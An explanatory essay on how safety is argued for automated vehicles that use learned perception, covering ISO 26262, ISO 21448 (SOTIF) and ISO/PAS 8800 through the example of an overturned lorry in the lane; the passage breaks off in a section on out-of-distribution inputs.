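# Scenario-based safety assurance for learned perception facing rare and unfamiliar inputs

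## Learned perception and the problem of assuring it

Scenario-based safety assurance is a way of arguing that an automated vehicle is safe enough to put on the road. Engineers describe traffic situations that the vehicle may meet, run it through a selection of them in simulation and on test tracks, and present the results as evidence. Manufacturers now apply the method to vehicles that depend on learned perception, which uses trained neural networks to turn sensor data into a description of the surroundings. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which a training program sets from examples, without a programmer writing down what a pedestrian looks like. A dangerous situation may therefore be missing from both the training examples and the list of tests.

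### From a sensor frame to a driving plan

*To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025) divides driving software into sensing, perception, planning and control. A single frame, meaning everything the sensors deliver in roughly a tenth of a second, passes through these stages in turn.

Cameras supply colour and texture. A car may carry six to eight of them, and each image is a grid of pixels with three colour values per pixel. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points, which gives the shape and distance of objects. Radar measures range and speed, and Kapse (2026) notes in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that it does so reliably even in bad weather. Most systems fuse the three because each sensor covers some weakness of the others.

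A detection network turns these arrays of numbers into a list of objects. Each entry has a box (position, size, heading), a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and usually a confidence score. Kapse points out that a detector typically passes on only the box and the label and discards the rest of the scene. Some networks also produce an occupancy grid by dividing the space around the car into small cells and estimating whether each one is filled. The grid can mark a cell as full even when none of the network's classes fits the object inside.

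Tracking links the boxes from one frame to the next, so that a car labelled 17 keeps that label. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting an object's position and correcting the prediction with a new detection. Suppose the car ahead is 20 metres away and the gap is closing at 5 metres per second. A tenth of a second later, the filter predicts 19.5 metres. If the new detection puts the car at 19.7, the filter's estimate falls between the two, nearer to whichever figure has the smaller uncertainty. The tracker can use prediction alone to keep following an object that the detector misses for a frame or two, but it can't start a track for an object that the detector never finds.

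A further module forecasts where each tracked object will go, and the planner then chooses a path. The planner in such a pipeline does not work from the images. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a paper on joint perception and prediction, states that the interfaces between modules often pass on only selected descriptors, such as position, velocity, acceleration and distance. Errors in early modules therefore affect later ones. If the list has no entry for an object lying in the lane, the planner computes a path through that object.

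Newer designs merge these steps. An end-to-end system maps sensor data directly to a planned path, and Stratil and colleagues name Wayve and NVIDIA as companies using this approach. They say that losing the readable list of objects makes validation harder. Vision-language-action models add a language model trained on text and images, in the hope that its general knowledge will help in unusual situations. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single models that do everything from dual systems, in which a slow vision-language model guides a fast planner.

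The robotaxi company Waymo uses a mixture. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one network fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and into embeddings, which are strings of numbers with no fixed human meaning. A vision-language model handles rare scenes. In the company's example, a vehicle is on fire, and the model can prompt the car to turn round or take another route even if the lanes are physically clear. A decoder then generates paths, and a separate onboard layer checks them. The post gives no figures for how often the vision-language model handles such scenes correctly. Hu and colleagues find that models mapping vision straight to action remain fragile in situations scarce in the training data, so merging the modules does not by itself remove the difficulty.

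### What a test score measures

Each training example pairs some sensor data with the right answer, for instance an image on which people have drawn boxes around the cars. The network produces its own boxes, a loss function scores how far they are from the right ones, and the training program nudges the parameters so that the loss falls. It repeats this millions of times. For a network f and n examples, the quantity it drives down is the average loss:

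R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the sensor data of example i, yᵢ the right answer, and L the loss. Statisticians call the procedure empirical risk minimisation. The developers want a low average loss over everything the vehicle will meet, R(f) = E[L(f(x), y)], where the expectation is over the unknown distribution P of real road inputs. Because P is unknown, they can only estimate R(f), and they set data aside to do so.

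A large network can do well on its training examples partly by memorising them, so its score on those examples says little about how it will perform on new inputs. Developers use a validation set to choose between versions of the network and keep a test set for the final evaluation. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, ask for further separation between development and testing, with independent testers carrying out the verification before deployment.

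If the test images are drawn independently from the same distribution as the inputs on the road, a large test set gives a precise estimate of the network's error rate on the road. With an error rate p and n test images, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). A network that errs on 2% of 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.14 percentage points, so its true error rate very probably lies between 1.7% and 2.3%. The formula holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test images. Hodge and colleagues call this the closed-world assumption, and it does not hold on roads. A network trained on daytime images may have to work at night. Electric scooters came into use after engineers had collected many of the standard datasets, and Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, expect a detector trained on such data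 to label the rider a pedestrian. The forecasting module would then predict that the rider moves at walking pace.

Even where the assumption holds, an average error rate hides failures on rare inputs. If one road frame in a million shows an overturned lorry, a test set of 10,000 frames has about a 1% chance of containing at least one. Failing on every overturned lorry would raise a network's overall error rate by only 0.0001 percentage points. Standard loss functions make this worse because they weight every example equally, as Abrecht and colleagues observe, so missing the lorry counts for no more than missing a parked van across the street.

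A network with a good score can still fail in two ways. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, distinguish a lack of generalisation, where the system reacts unpredictably to new events, from a lack of robustness, where it treats similar inputs inconsistently. The lorry is mainly a problem of generalisation, though a detector that finds it in one frame and misses it in the next also lacks robustness.

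### Hazard, risk, assurance, safety case and design domain

Safety engineering has its own vocabulary, older than neural networks, and some of the words mean something else in machine learning.

A hazard is a condition or behaviour of the vehicle that can lead to harm. Abrecht and colleagues describe a network that misses a stop sign because someone has placed a specially designed patch in the scene. The missed sign is an error in the network's output, the hazard is the car driving into the junction without stopping, and the harm is any collision that results. If the junction is empty, the hazard causes no harm. Not every error produces a hazard either, so counting a network's errors is a poor way to count hazards. For example, if the network mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for a different sign that also requires a stop, the car still stops.

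Risk is usually calculated as how often a harmful situation arises (exposure) times how bad the result is (severity), a formula Abrecht and colleagues also give. Suppose one fault makes a car brake needlessly every 10,000 kilometres, and another makes it miss a pedestrian in dark clothing every 10 million kilometres. If missing the pedestrian does a thousand times as much harm, the two faults carry equal risk. In machine learning, "risk" means the average loss R(f) defined earlier, which doesn't account for injury unless the developers add weights for it.

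Assurance is the work of gathering, communicating and challenging the evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Being safe is different from being assured. For example, a prototype that has driven 1,000 kilometres without incident may be very safe, but that distance is far too short to tell.

Engineers set out the result in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Hodge and colleagues describe how to build one for a vehicle with learned components. Engineers start with a requirement for the whole vehicle, such as not hitting people crossing the road. They then work out what the pedestrian detector must do to meet it, such as detecting a person far enough ahead for the car to stop. Finally, they add test results showing that the detector does this, along with the assumptions about roads and weather on which the tests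 depend. The first United Nations regulation for driverless vehicles, adopted in June 2026, takes a safety-case approach (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

The stated context is largely the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as roads, weather, speeds and traffic. The definition the car industry generally accepts, from the engineering association SAE International, includes limits of geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular road features. A mountain pass is outside the ODD of a car built for motorways. The domain can also shrink after launch. In November 2026 California regulators barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after a series of incidents, and the company then stopped driving on interstates nationwide. Hogan,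 in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, writes that this left the fleet mainly on local roads and minor state highways.

Hodge and colleagues warn that nobody may assume the safety guarantees still hold once a vehicle leaves its ODD. Staying inside the ODD offers limited protection, because an ODD is only a description in words, such as "motorway, daylight, no snow". Abrecht and colleagues argue that this description will always be coarse, since nobody can specify the road down to the pattern of pixels. A scene can meet every condition in the ODD and still be an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the data the network learned from.

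### The overturned lorry

The running example is a lorry lying overturned across the lane at dawn, its pale roof facing the approaching car. No training image shows anything like it. The car is on a dry motorway, well inside its ODD, and all its sensors work.

The cameras record a large pale rectangle against a pale sky, with no wheels, windscreen or tail lights visible. A detector trained on upright lorries might still output "lorry", but it might also output a low-confidence box, a road sign, or nothing. The lidar receives reflections from the roof, and an occupancy grid may well mark those cells as occupied. But if the box flickers from frame to frame, the tracker may discard it, and what reaches the planner then depends on how the designers chose to resolve disagreements between the grid and the list of detected boxes. The car may well brake in time. The problem for the safety case is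 that the developers do not know which of these outcomes will occur until someone tests the situation, and they cannot work it out from the test score.

Something close to this happened in Taiwan on 1 June 2020. According to Taiwan News' *Video shows Tesla on autopilot slam into truck on Taiwan highway* (2020), a delivery truck rolled over on a motorway at 6:35 in the morning, and a Tesla drove into it nine minutes later. The driver told police that he had set Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, to 110 kilometres per hour and had expected it to stop for obstacles. Taiwan English News' *Tesla on autopilot crashes into overturned truck* (2020) adds that the truck driver was standing 25 to 30 metres behind his vehicle to warn traffic, and that smoke came off the Tesla's tyres only as it reached him. At that speed a car covers 30 metres in one second and needs about 65 metres to stop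 under hard braking. The Tesla went through the roof of the truck, but nobody was hurt.

This crash is limited evidence about perception. Autopilot requires an attentive human driver, so the car was not driving itself as a robotaxi does. Other Tesla owners guessed that the white paint, the odd shape and the glare of the sun were to blame, but the police had not settled the cause when the reports appeared. A car expert cited by Taiwan News offered a different explanation, that the automatic brake acted only for moving vehicles and gave a warning for stationary ones. If so, the car did what its designers had specified, and better training images would not have helped. A fatal crash into an overturned lorry in Fontana, California, in May 2021 is even less informative about perception, since CBS News' *Federal Officials Now Investigating Deadly Tesla-Involved Crash On May 5 In Fontana* could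 not establish whether Autopilot was on. The two cases do show that cars encounter overturned lorries and that hitting one can kill. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, also reports that some cars' assistance systems struggle to detect the rear end of an ordinary upright trailer.

After the first crash involving an overturned lorry, any competent developer would collect pictures of overturned lorries, add them to the training data and write a test. This may well fix the problem for lorries, but it does not strengthen the safety claim about everything else. Waymo's cars were running in 15 US cities by August 2026 and, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), they kept meeting situations they were not prepared for.

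A safety claim about inputs that nobody listed has to rest on indirect evidence, because someone must think of an input, and so add it to the list, before testing it directly. For the lorry, this evidence might come from trials with other large obstacles that resemble it in some relevant way, or from how often new kinds of obstacle still appear in the fleet's records. It might also come from a component that detects that the frame is unfamiliar and slows the car while it still has room to stop.

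## Faults and insufficient performance: how ISO 26262 and SOTIF define a hazard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) divides harm from a vehicle's electronics between two standards. ISO 26262, on functional safety, covers harm caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers harm from a system that works as built but isn't good enough for the situation. A third document, ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both to machine learning. The overturned lorry falls mainly under ISO 21448, because the two standards define a hazard differently.

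### How ISO 26262 grades a hazard

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) covers the concept phase, which comes before detailed design. Engineers start with an item definition, which describes the function they are studying, such as automatic emergency braking, and its boundaries. They then carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Finally, they write a functional safety concept, which contains the requirements meant to keep the function safe.

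*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) divides the HARA into three steps. Engineers first list possible malfunctions by brainstorming, asking how each part could fail, or consulting field records. Emergency braking, for example, might activate without reason, fail to activate, or brake too weakly. They then consider each malfunction in various driving situations. Braking without reason is harmless in an empty car park but can kill on a motorway with a lorry close behind. ISO 26262 calls this combination of malfunction and situation a hazardous event.

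The third step is to rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain). Controllability is how well the people involved could still avoid the accident, and runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Exposure runs from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently). It is how often the vehicle is in a situation that would be dangerous if the failure happened then, as *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* (2014) explains. Newcomers often confuse exposure with the chance that the part fails, but a commuter's car has high exposure to motorway traffic even if its brakes never fail.

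The three ratings together give the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), and there is a shortcut for reading it off. Add the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A sum of 6 or less, or a zero on any scale, gives no ASIL. Engineers write QM, for "quality management", in that case, meaning that a company's ordinary quality procedures are enough. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, reproduce the full table. Its rows for the worst severity, S3, are these:

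| Exposure | C1 (simply controllable) | C2 (normally controllable) | C3 (difficult or uncontrollable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 (very low) | QM | QM | A |
| E2 (low) | QM | A | B |
| E3 (medium) | A | B | C |
| E4 (high) | B | C | D |

Every hazardous event with an ASIL needs a safety goal, such as "the car shall not brake without reason". The ASIL determines which ISO 26262 requirements the developers must meet, and these are far stricter for D than for A. Abbaspour and colleagues rate the unintended firing of an airbag as D, failed brake lights as B, and the loss of both rear lights as A.

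### What the grading does to rare situations

In the last column of the table, severity and controllability are at their worst, but the grade still falls from D to A as exposure falls from E4 to E1. According to the guidance annexed to Part 3, an E4 situation occurs on almost every drive and an E1 situation less than once a year for most drivers. Meeting a lorry on its side across the lane is E1 at most. Although the crash could kill everyone in the car, engineers who rate a braking failure for that situation alone would give it an A, the lowest of the four levels.

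This is sensible for a single situation, because a fault that does harm only when it coincides with a rare event will do harm rarely. It becomes a problem when there are many rare situations. Suppose there are 1,500 kinds of strange obstacle and a typical driver meets each kind once in a hundred years. Each kind is E1, so each is rated ASIL A. Together, though, the driver meets them 15 times a year. That is more than once a month, so a single hazardous event with the same exposure would be E3 and rated ASIL C. The HARA rates each combination of hazard and situation separately and doesn't add up the exposures.

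ISO 26262 addresses part of this problem. Under Part 3, the level of detail in the list of situations must not lower the ASIL inappropriately. An engineer who has split "stationary obstacle on a motorway" into lorries, trees, mattresses and lost trailers must therefore regroup them. A safety goal that covers several hazardous events also takes the highest ASIL among them. "The car shall brake for a stationary obstacle" covers the tail of a traffic jam, which many drivers meet on most working days, so the goal would probably be rated ASIL D, and that rating would also apply to the lorry. However, the rule depends on engineers recognising which situations belong together, and they cannot group a situation missing from their list.

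Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Quantitative Risk Norm* that the list of situations is the weak point for a driverless car. A conventional function such as power steering has a limited job, so a limited number of situations matter. An automated driving system's job is closer to "drive safely from A to B", and the number of situations relevant to that job is virtually infinite unless the ODD is very narrow.

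They also object to treating exposure as a given. Their example is a fault that limits braking to 4 metres per second squared on dry asphalt. With a human driver, engineers can look up how often people need to brake harder than that. An automated system that detects the fault can leave longer gaps and slow down earlier, so it will rarely need to brake harder. Its exposure then depends on its own driving, and a safety argument that uses this exposure as an input risks being circular. Exposure to conditions such as snow also varies with place and season, whereas a HARA fixes one value for the whole life of the car.

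Warg and colleagues propose to start from outcomes. The developers define consequence classes, such as light injury, severe injury and death, and set a maximum frequency for each. They then divide all possible incidents into types so that every conceivable incident falls into exactly one. For each consequence class j, the following must hold:

Σₖ f(j, k) < F(j)

Here f(j, k) is how often incidents of type k lead to consequence j, and F(j) is the maximum for that consequence. A type might be "hits a pedestrian at more than 10 km/h" or "hits a stationary object". Hitting an overturned lorry belongs to the second type even if nobody anticipated it, so the list is complete by construction. The maximum applies to the total, which also solves the adding-up problem.

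However, developers now have to know the frequencies. To show that collisions with stationary objects stay below the maximum frequency, they need an estimate that includes collisions with objects they never imagined. Warg and colleagues acknowledge that much of the complexity moves to a later stage of design, where engineers will still have to analyse scenarios.

### Why the missed lorry is not a fault

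ISO 26262 distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. A fault is an abnormal condition in a part. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, repeating the standard's wording, defines an error as a discrepancy between a computed value and the true one. A failure is the loss of the behaviour the part should have shown. For example, if a memory chip flips one bit in a stored parameter of the object detector, the flipped bit is a fault, the network's wrong confidence score is an error, and the failure occurs when the emergency brake doesn't act.

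Engineers have good defences against such a chain of events. They can store a checksum that reveals the altered memory, or have a second computer run the same calculation and compare the results. They use reviews and structured tests to find mistakes in the code.

None of this helps when the detector misses the lorry, because nothing in the car is broken. Every parameter has the value set in training, and the processor does the arithmetic correctly. A second computer running the same network also outputs no box for the lorry, so the two results agree and the comparison raises no alarm.

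ISO places shortcomings like the missing box under ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262, because they call for different countermeasures and because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe. Part 3 of ISO 26262 also excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems from its scope. The missing box could still be called an error, since there is a lorry in the lane and the computed list of objects doesn't include it. The definition that Ansys repeats allows for errors from unforeseen operating conditions even when there is no fault. The gap in the training data could also be called a design mistake, which would make it a systematic fault, the kind that ISO 26262 covers. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the full title of ISO 21448, acknowledges that this second reading is possible.

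The boundary between ISO 26262 and SOTIF is therefore partly an agreement about which hazards each standard covers. A manufacturer can meet every requirement of ISO 26262 at ASIL D and still have no evidence about how its detector responds to an overturned lorry.

### A QM grade and a dangerous feature

Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm argue against reading QM as "not relevant to safety" and leaving the component out of later analysis, as some engineers do. They write that many of the parts a perception network depends on carry a QM grade in driver-assistance systems, including image preprocessing units and the processors that run the network. The usual reason is that a human driver supervises the car and is expected to step in.

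The paper examines one case in detail, a hands-off driving feature that designers restrict to divided motorways with clear markings. A perception module must determine whether the car is on such a road. The paper considers a hazard in which the car is on a different road that runs close to a motorway and looks like one. The module wrongly locates the car on the motorway, the car offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts. The feature then computes a wrong path, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object.

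Abbaspour and colleagues rate this event twice. In the ISO 26262 analysis it gets S2 (severe injuries, survival probable), E2 and C2, which sum to 6, so the result is QM and no safe state is required. The SOTIF analysis gives the same severity and controllability ratings. Because both are above zero, the developers must assess the residual risk, however rare the event is. This matters a great deal for rare hazards such as overturned lorries.

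The QM grade also rests on the assumption that a driver would normally regain control. A driver who has just taken both hands off the wheel, believing the road is suitable, may react late. If controllability were rated C3, the sum would be 7 and the event would be rated ASIL A.

The case is a desk exercise in which the paper assigns its own ratings and assumes, without measurement, that the residual risk exceeds the acceptable level. It shows that a QM grade and a SOTIF hazard can coexist, but not how often QM components have hurt anyone.

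The paper's proposed remedies also don't define how to count mistakes. One requirement is that at least 99% of decisions about whether the car is inside its ODD be correct, with no more than one false decision in ten hours. Another is that the module compute its confidence at least five times a second, which gives 180,000 values in ten hours at the minimum rate. If each value counted as a decision, 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 mistakes in that time, not one. The two limits are consistent only if mistakes are counted in some other way, perhaps by treating a long run of wrong values as one mistake.

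### From triggering condition to harm

ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) adopts that definition but replaces "malfunctioning" with "hazardous", so a car can present a hazard even when every part is in working order.

Under SOTIF, the cause of a hazard is a functional insufficiency, and ISO distinguishes two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the developers asked for, such as a list of road signs that omits an uncommon one. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, such as the range of a sensor. The crash in Taiwan could have been either. If the detector failed to recognise the truck, its performance was insufficient. If the brake acted only for moving vehicles, as one expert suggested, the car worked as specified but the specification was insufficient.

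An insufficiency can be present in a car for years without consequence until a triggering condition activates it. ISO defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that starts a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, a car on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The insufficiency is the inaccurate perception. The triggering condition is whatever made this particular sign look like a vehicle, not just the presence of a sign, since the car passes thousands of signs without braking.

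The activated insufficiency makes one component produce a wrong output, which ISO calls an output insufficiency. Alone or combined with wrong outputs from other components, that output leads to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, here the needless braking, which creates a hazard. A hazardous event occurs if the scenario also contains something that can turn the hazard into an accident, such as a van close behind. Harm follows if nobody controls the event in time.

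ISO also distinguishes an insufficiency that is dangerous by itself (single-point) from one that is dangerous only in combination with others (multiple-point). The classification depends on the car's architecture as well as the network. If the car brakes for anything in its occupancy grid, a detector that misses the lorry is a multiple-point insufficiency, because the grid would have to miss it too. If the planner uses only the detector's list of boxes, the same weakness is single-point.

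The model also includes human behaviour. ISO calls it indirect misuse when a driver falls asleep while an assistance system steers. The sleeping driver doesn't cause the system to behave dangerously, but can't correct it if it does. In ISO's example, harm occurs only if the driver is inattentive, one condition makes the steering go wrong, and another prevents the driver-monitoring camera from detecting the inattention. A robotaxi has no driver, so its own perception and planning have to prevent the harm.

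### Looking for triggering conditions

Much of the work under ISO 21448 is finding triggering conditions before vehicles encounter them on the road. Clause 7 has developers look for them in the planning algorithms, the sensors and actuators, and foreseeable misuse. ISO calls a candidate a "potential" triggering condition until someone has established that it can cause a dangerous reaction.

Some teams work forwards from a list of candidate triggering conditions. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) starts from the ODD, adds one candidate condition, and checks whether the function's output could lead to hazardous behaviour. It identifies two hazards in its use case: a collision because the car cannot stop completely before an obstacle, and emergency braking for an object that isn't there. As Abbaspour and colleagues do, it rates the events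 following ISO 26262 but does not use the resulting ASIL.

Adding conditions one at a time makes it easy to see what caused a failure, but it can miss failures that need several conditions at once. ISO notes that several conditions may build up gradually before the system misbehaves. A detector might find a pale lorry upright against a pale sky, and a dark lorry on its side, yet miss a pale lorry on its side at dawn. Testing combinations quickly becomes a large task, because forty conditions make 40 single tests, 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, and each condition can also vary in degree.

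Other teams start with unsafe behaviour and work backwards to its causes. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, analysts model who or what controls the vehicle, then identify which control actions would be unsafe. Abbaspour and colleagues use a related technique, a cause tree, for their hands-off feature. For the lorry, such a tree might start with "the planner does not brake", followed by "no object in the list". That would then split into two branches, one in which the detector outputs no box and one in which the tracker discards a box that flickers. One cause of the first branch is an object whose shape was absent from the training data.

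With this reasoning, an analyst can identify the lorry's problem without having thought of lorries. It can justify a general measure, such as braking for any solid object, whatever its class. But "a shape absent from the training data" describes an unlimited set of objects, and the tree doesn't help engineers choose which of them to put on a test track or estimate how often the car will meet one.

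### Known and unknown, hazardous and harmless

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by two questions: whether the developers know of the scenario, and whether the system would behave dangerously in it.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to make the two hazardous areas small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. When a test driver finds a scenario in which the car behaves dangerously, the scenario moves from area 3 to area 2. It moves to area 1 once the developers have fixed the behaviour and tested the fix. If a developer has never considered an overturned lorry, that scenario is in area 3 or area 4, and the developer cannot know which.

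The area a scenario belongs to depends on the system and what its developer has tested, as well as on the road. The same lorry may be in area 1 for a company that has tested it and in area 3 for a competitor. Retraining a network changes its parameters, so a scenario that was in area 1 may no longer belong there until someone tests it again. A scenario can also be only partly known. A developer may have a passed test on file for "large obstacle in the lane" that used a parked van, and still not know how the system handles a lorry's pale roof against a pale sky.

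The standard's later clauses are organized by area. Clause 10 covers known scenarios. Developers verify sensing, planning and actuation separately, then verify the integrated system and evaluate the residual risk from known hazardous scenarios. This engineering is demanding but familiar, since developers can turn each scenario into a test.

Clause 11 covers unknown scenarios, so developers have no specific cases to test. It requires validation results for unknown hazardous scenarios and an evaluation of the residual risk they leave. Developers need two quantities for this, which ISO defines separately. An acceptance criterion expresses a reasonable level of risk, for instance one accident per X kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. A validation target is what developers must observe to argue that the criterion is met, for instance no hazardous behaviour in an endurance run of Y hours.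 The distance needed for a convincing result can be very long. Long drives on ordinary roads count as evidence because they expose the car to situations that nobody selected in advance.

Under Clause 12, the developers weigh all the evidence and recommend whether to release the function. Clause 13, which ISO added in the 2022 edition, calls for field observation and a process for evaluating and resolving problems after customers begin to use the function. Its inclusion implies that some area 3 scenarios will remain at release.

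### What "unreasonable" and "foreseeable" leave open

Both standards aim at the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk judged "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". The definition contains no number and does not specify whose concepts are valid. ISO's text uses the placeholders X in the acceptance criterion and Y in the validation target, and the developer has to choose and justify the values.

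Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles that developers use to decide whether a risk is acceptable. A positive risk balance requires the safety benefits to outweigh the new risks. The French rule GAMAB requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing one. ALARP requires developers to reduce risk to a level as low as reasonably practicable. Minimal endogenous mortality (MEM) limits how much a technology may add to the lowest natural death rate in the population.

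These criteria can give different answers about the same car. Suppose a robotaxi halves the total number of road deaths where it operates but kills slightly more cyclists than human drivers do. It has a positive risk balance and is globally better than what it replaced. An engineer applying ALARP would still ask whether a better cyclist detector is affordable and, if so, would require it. Warg and colleagues say it is an open question what is safe enough for automated driving, and they expect society and customers to set a political limit. This seems right, so a claim to have met ISO 21448 is hard to judge without knowing which criterion was used.

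ISO 21448 uses "reasonably foreseeable" more narrowly, to describe misuse, and excludes deliberate alterations to the system. ISO 26262's vocabulary, which ISO 21448 borrows, explains the phrase as technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence, but it does not set a rate below which a developer can ignore an event. What is foreseeable may also change quickly. After newspapers published the pictures from Taiwan, no developer could credibly call it unforeseeable that a driver would trust Autopilot to stop for an overturned truck. The truck itself isn't misuse by anybody in the car, so a developer cannot use the phrase to exclude it, and it still counts towards the residual risk, however surprising it was.

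### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for machine learning

ISO 21448 mentions machine learning but is not mainly about it. In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. A PAS is a "publicly available specification", which ISO uses to publish guidance before a full international standard is ready.

ISO/PAS 8800 keeps the division between the two older standards, adapting ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extending ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. Hazard analysis is outside its scope, so a developer must identify the vehicle-level hazards first. The document covers how to derive requirements on the AI component from those hazards, then covers the data, tests, and safety argument that follow.

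The largest change is that ISO/PAS 8800 treats the dataset as a safety-relevant product with its own life cycle, because a trained network gets its behaviour largely from examples. Developers write requirements for the dataset, then design, verify and maintain it. They also carry out a safety analysis to find gaps that could lead to dangerous outputs. Abbaspour and colleagues stress the two-way link between safety requirements and data requirements, so that each safety requirement can be traced to the data that supports it. After launch, developers collect field data, and a retrained model needs new validation and approval before it goes back on the road.

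Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies the document to a camera system that detects road signs. He begins with how many stop signs the vehicle as a whole may miss per 1,000 miles. The engineers use the number of stop signs on such a journey to convert this limit into a permissible probability of missing any one sign. Because the camera sees each sign in many frames, they also work out how many frames must contain a detection, and how far away the sign must be detected for the car to stop comfortably in bad conditions.

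This leads to three requirements. When a stop sign on the vehicle's path is within 80 metres, the network must detect it in 95% of frames. It must not report a sign where none exists in 99% of frames. It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

A target such as the 95% doesn't distinguish between missing random frames and missing the same sign in every frame. At 50 km/h a car covers the 80 metres in a little under six seconds, or about 58 frames at ten frames a second. If the network misses 5% of frames at random, it misses about three of the 58 and the car stops without trouble. But misses that come from a triggering condition aren't random, because a faded or half-hidden sign stays that way in every frame. A network that found 19 signs out of 20 in every frame and never found the twentieth would also score 95%, and the car would drive through one stop sign in 20. Hawkins'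 method offers a way to catch this, because each refined requirement must trace back to a safety requirement, a critical scenario or a cause of insufficiency.

His system also has a filter that rejects unsuitable images before they reach the network, for example because they are too dark, too noisy or come from a damaged camera. The filter would still let through a sharp, well-exposed image of something unfamiliar.

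According to the ISO document's introduction, the range of applications and the pace of change make detailed requirements impossible, so the document concentrates on principles for building a safety case specific to each project. It does not set a required error rate for a pedestrian detector, for example. According to ISO's summary, it covers machine learning in general and does not go into particular methods such as deep neural networks, which most learned perception uses.

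The 2024 text is already due for replacement. ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026, after abandoning two earlier follow-up projects. A new multi-part series entered the work programme on 7 October 2026, beginning with ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. The second part will apply to any AI technology and leave the details of machine learning to later parts. A working group also started a technical report in June 2026 on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive cases, and Part 3 of ISO 26262 is up for revision. The new series is still at an early stage, so for now developers have the 2024 text.

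### The overturned lorry under the three documents

Suppose the car approaching the lorry is a driverless robotaxi. Under ISO 26262, the engineers consider the malfunction "does not brake for a stationary obstacle". They rate its severity S3 because the car is travelling at motorway speed, its controllability C3 because no driver can intervene, and its exposure E4 because traffic jams are common. These ratings give the safety goal an ASIL D. To meet it, the developers add duplicate processors, memory checks and a second path to the brakes. All of these work as the car approaches the lorry, but the planner still receives a list of objects that omits the lorry.

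Under ISO 21448, the insufficiency is the detector's reliance on features such as wheels, windscreens and tail lights to recognise lorries, and the triggering condition is a view of a lorry's roof against a sky of similar colour. If the specification required only the detection of vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, it may also be insufficient, because it did not require the car to stop for a large object of unknown class.

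If the Clause 7 analysis identified "vehicle in an unusual position", the lorry is in area 2. The developers can then change the system, for example by letting the occupancy grid trigger the brakes, or restrict it to lower speeds, and test the result. If the analysis missed it, the lorry is in area 3, and the safety case accounts for it only as part of an overall estimate for unknown scenarios. The car would still hit the lorry even if that estimate were correct and the release justified.

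ISO/PAS 8800 gives the developers another chance to notice the gap by examining their data. Suppose the network is required to detect any solid object wide enough to damage the car from at least about 65 metres away, the distance the car needs to stop from 110 km/h. The developers must then show which objects they trained and tested the network on. A simple count would show that all the lorries in the dataset are upright if they recorded each vehicle's orientation, but the dataset would look complete if they recorded only type, colour and distance.

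## Out-of-distribution inputs, rare inputs and inputs outside the design domain

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that differs from a given model's training data. The term is distinct from "rare input", "corner case" and "input outside the operational design domain (ODD)", though engineers often use them interchangeably. An overturned lorry, for example, can be both OOD and rare while still being inside the ODD. A record showing that a car never left its ODD is therefore not evidence that all of its detector's inputs resembled the training data.

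### Distribution shift

Statisticians factor the joint distribution of the pairs (x, y), sensor input and right answer, into two parts:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

Here p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) is the probability of each answer given the input. Distribution shift means that pairs of inputs and answers on the road follow a different joint distribution from the training pairs.

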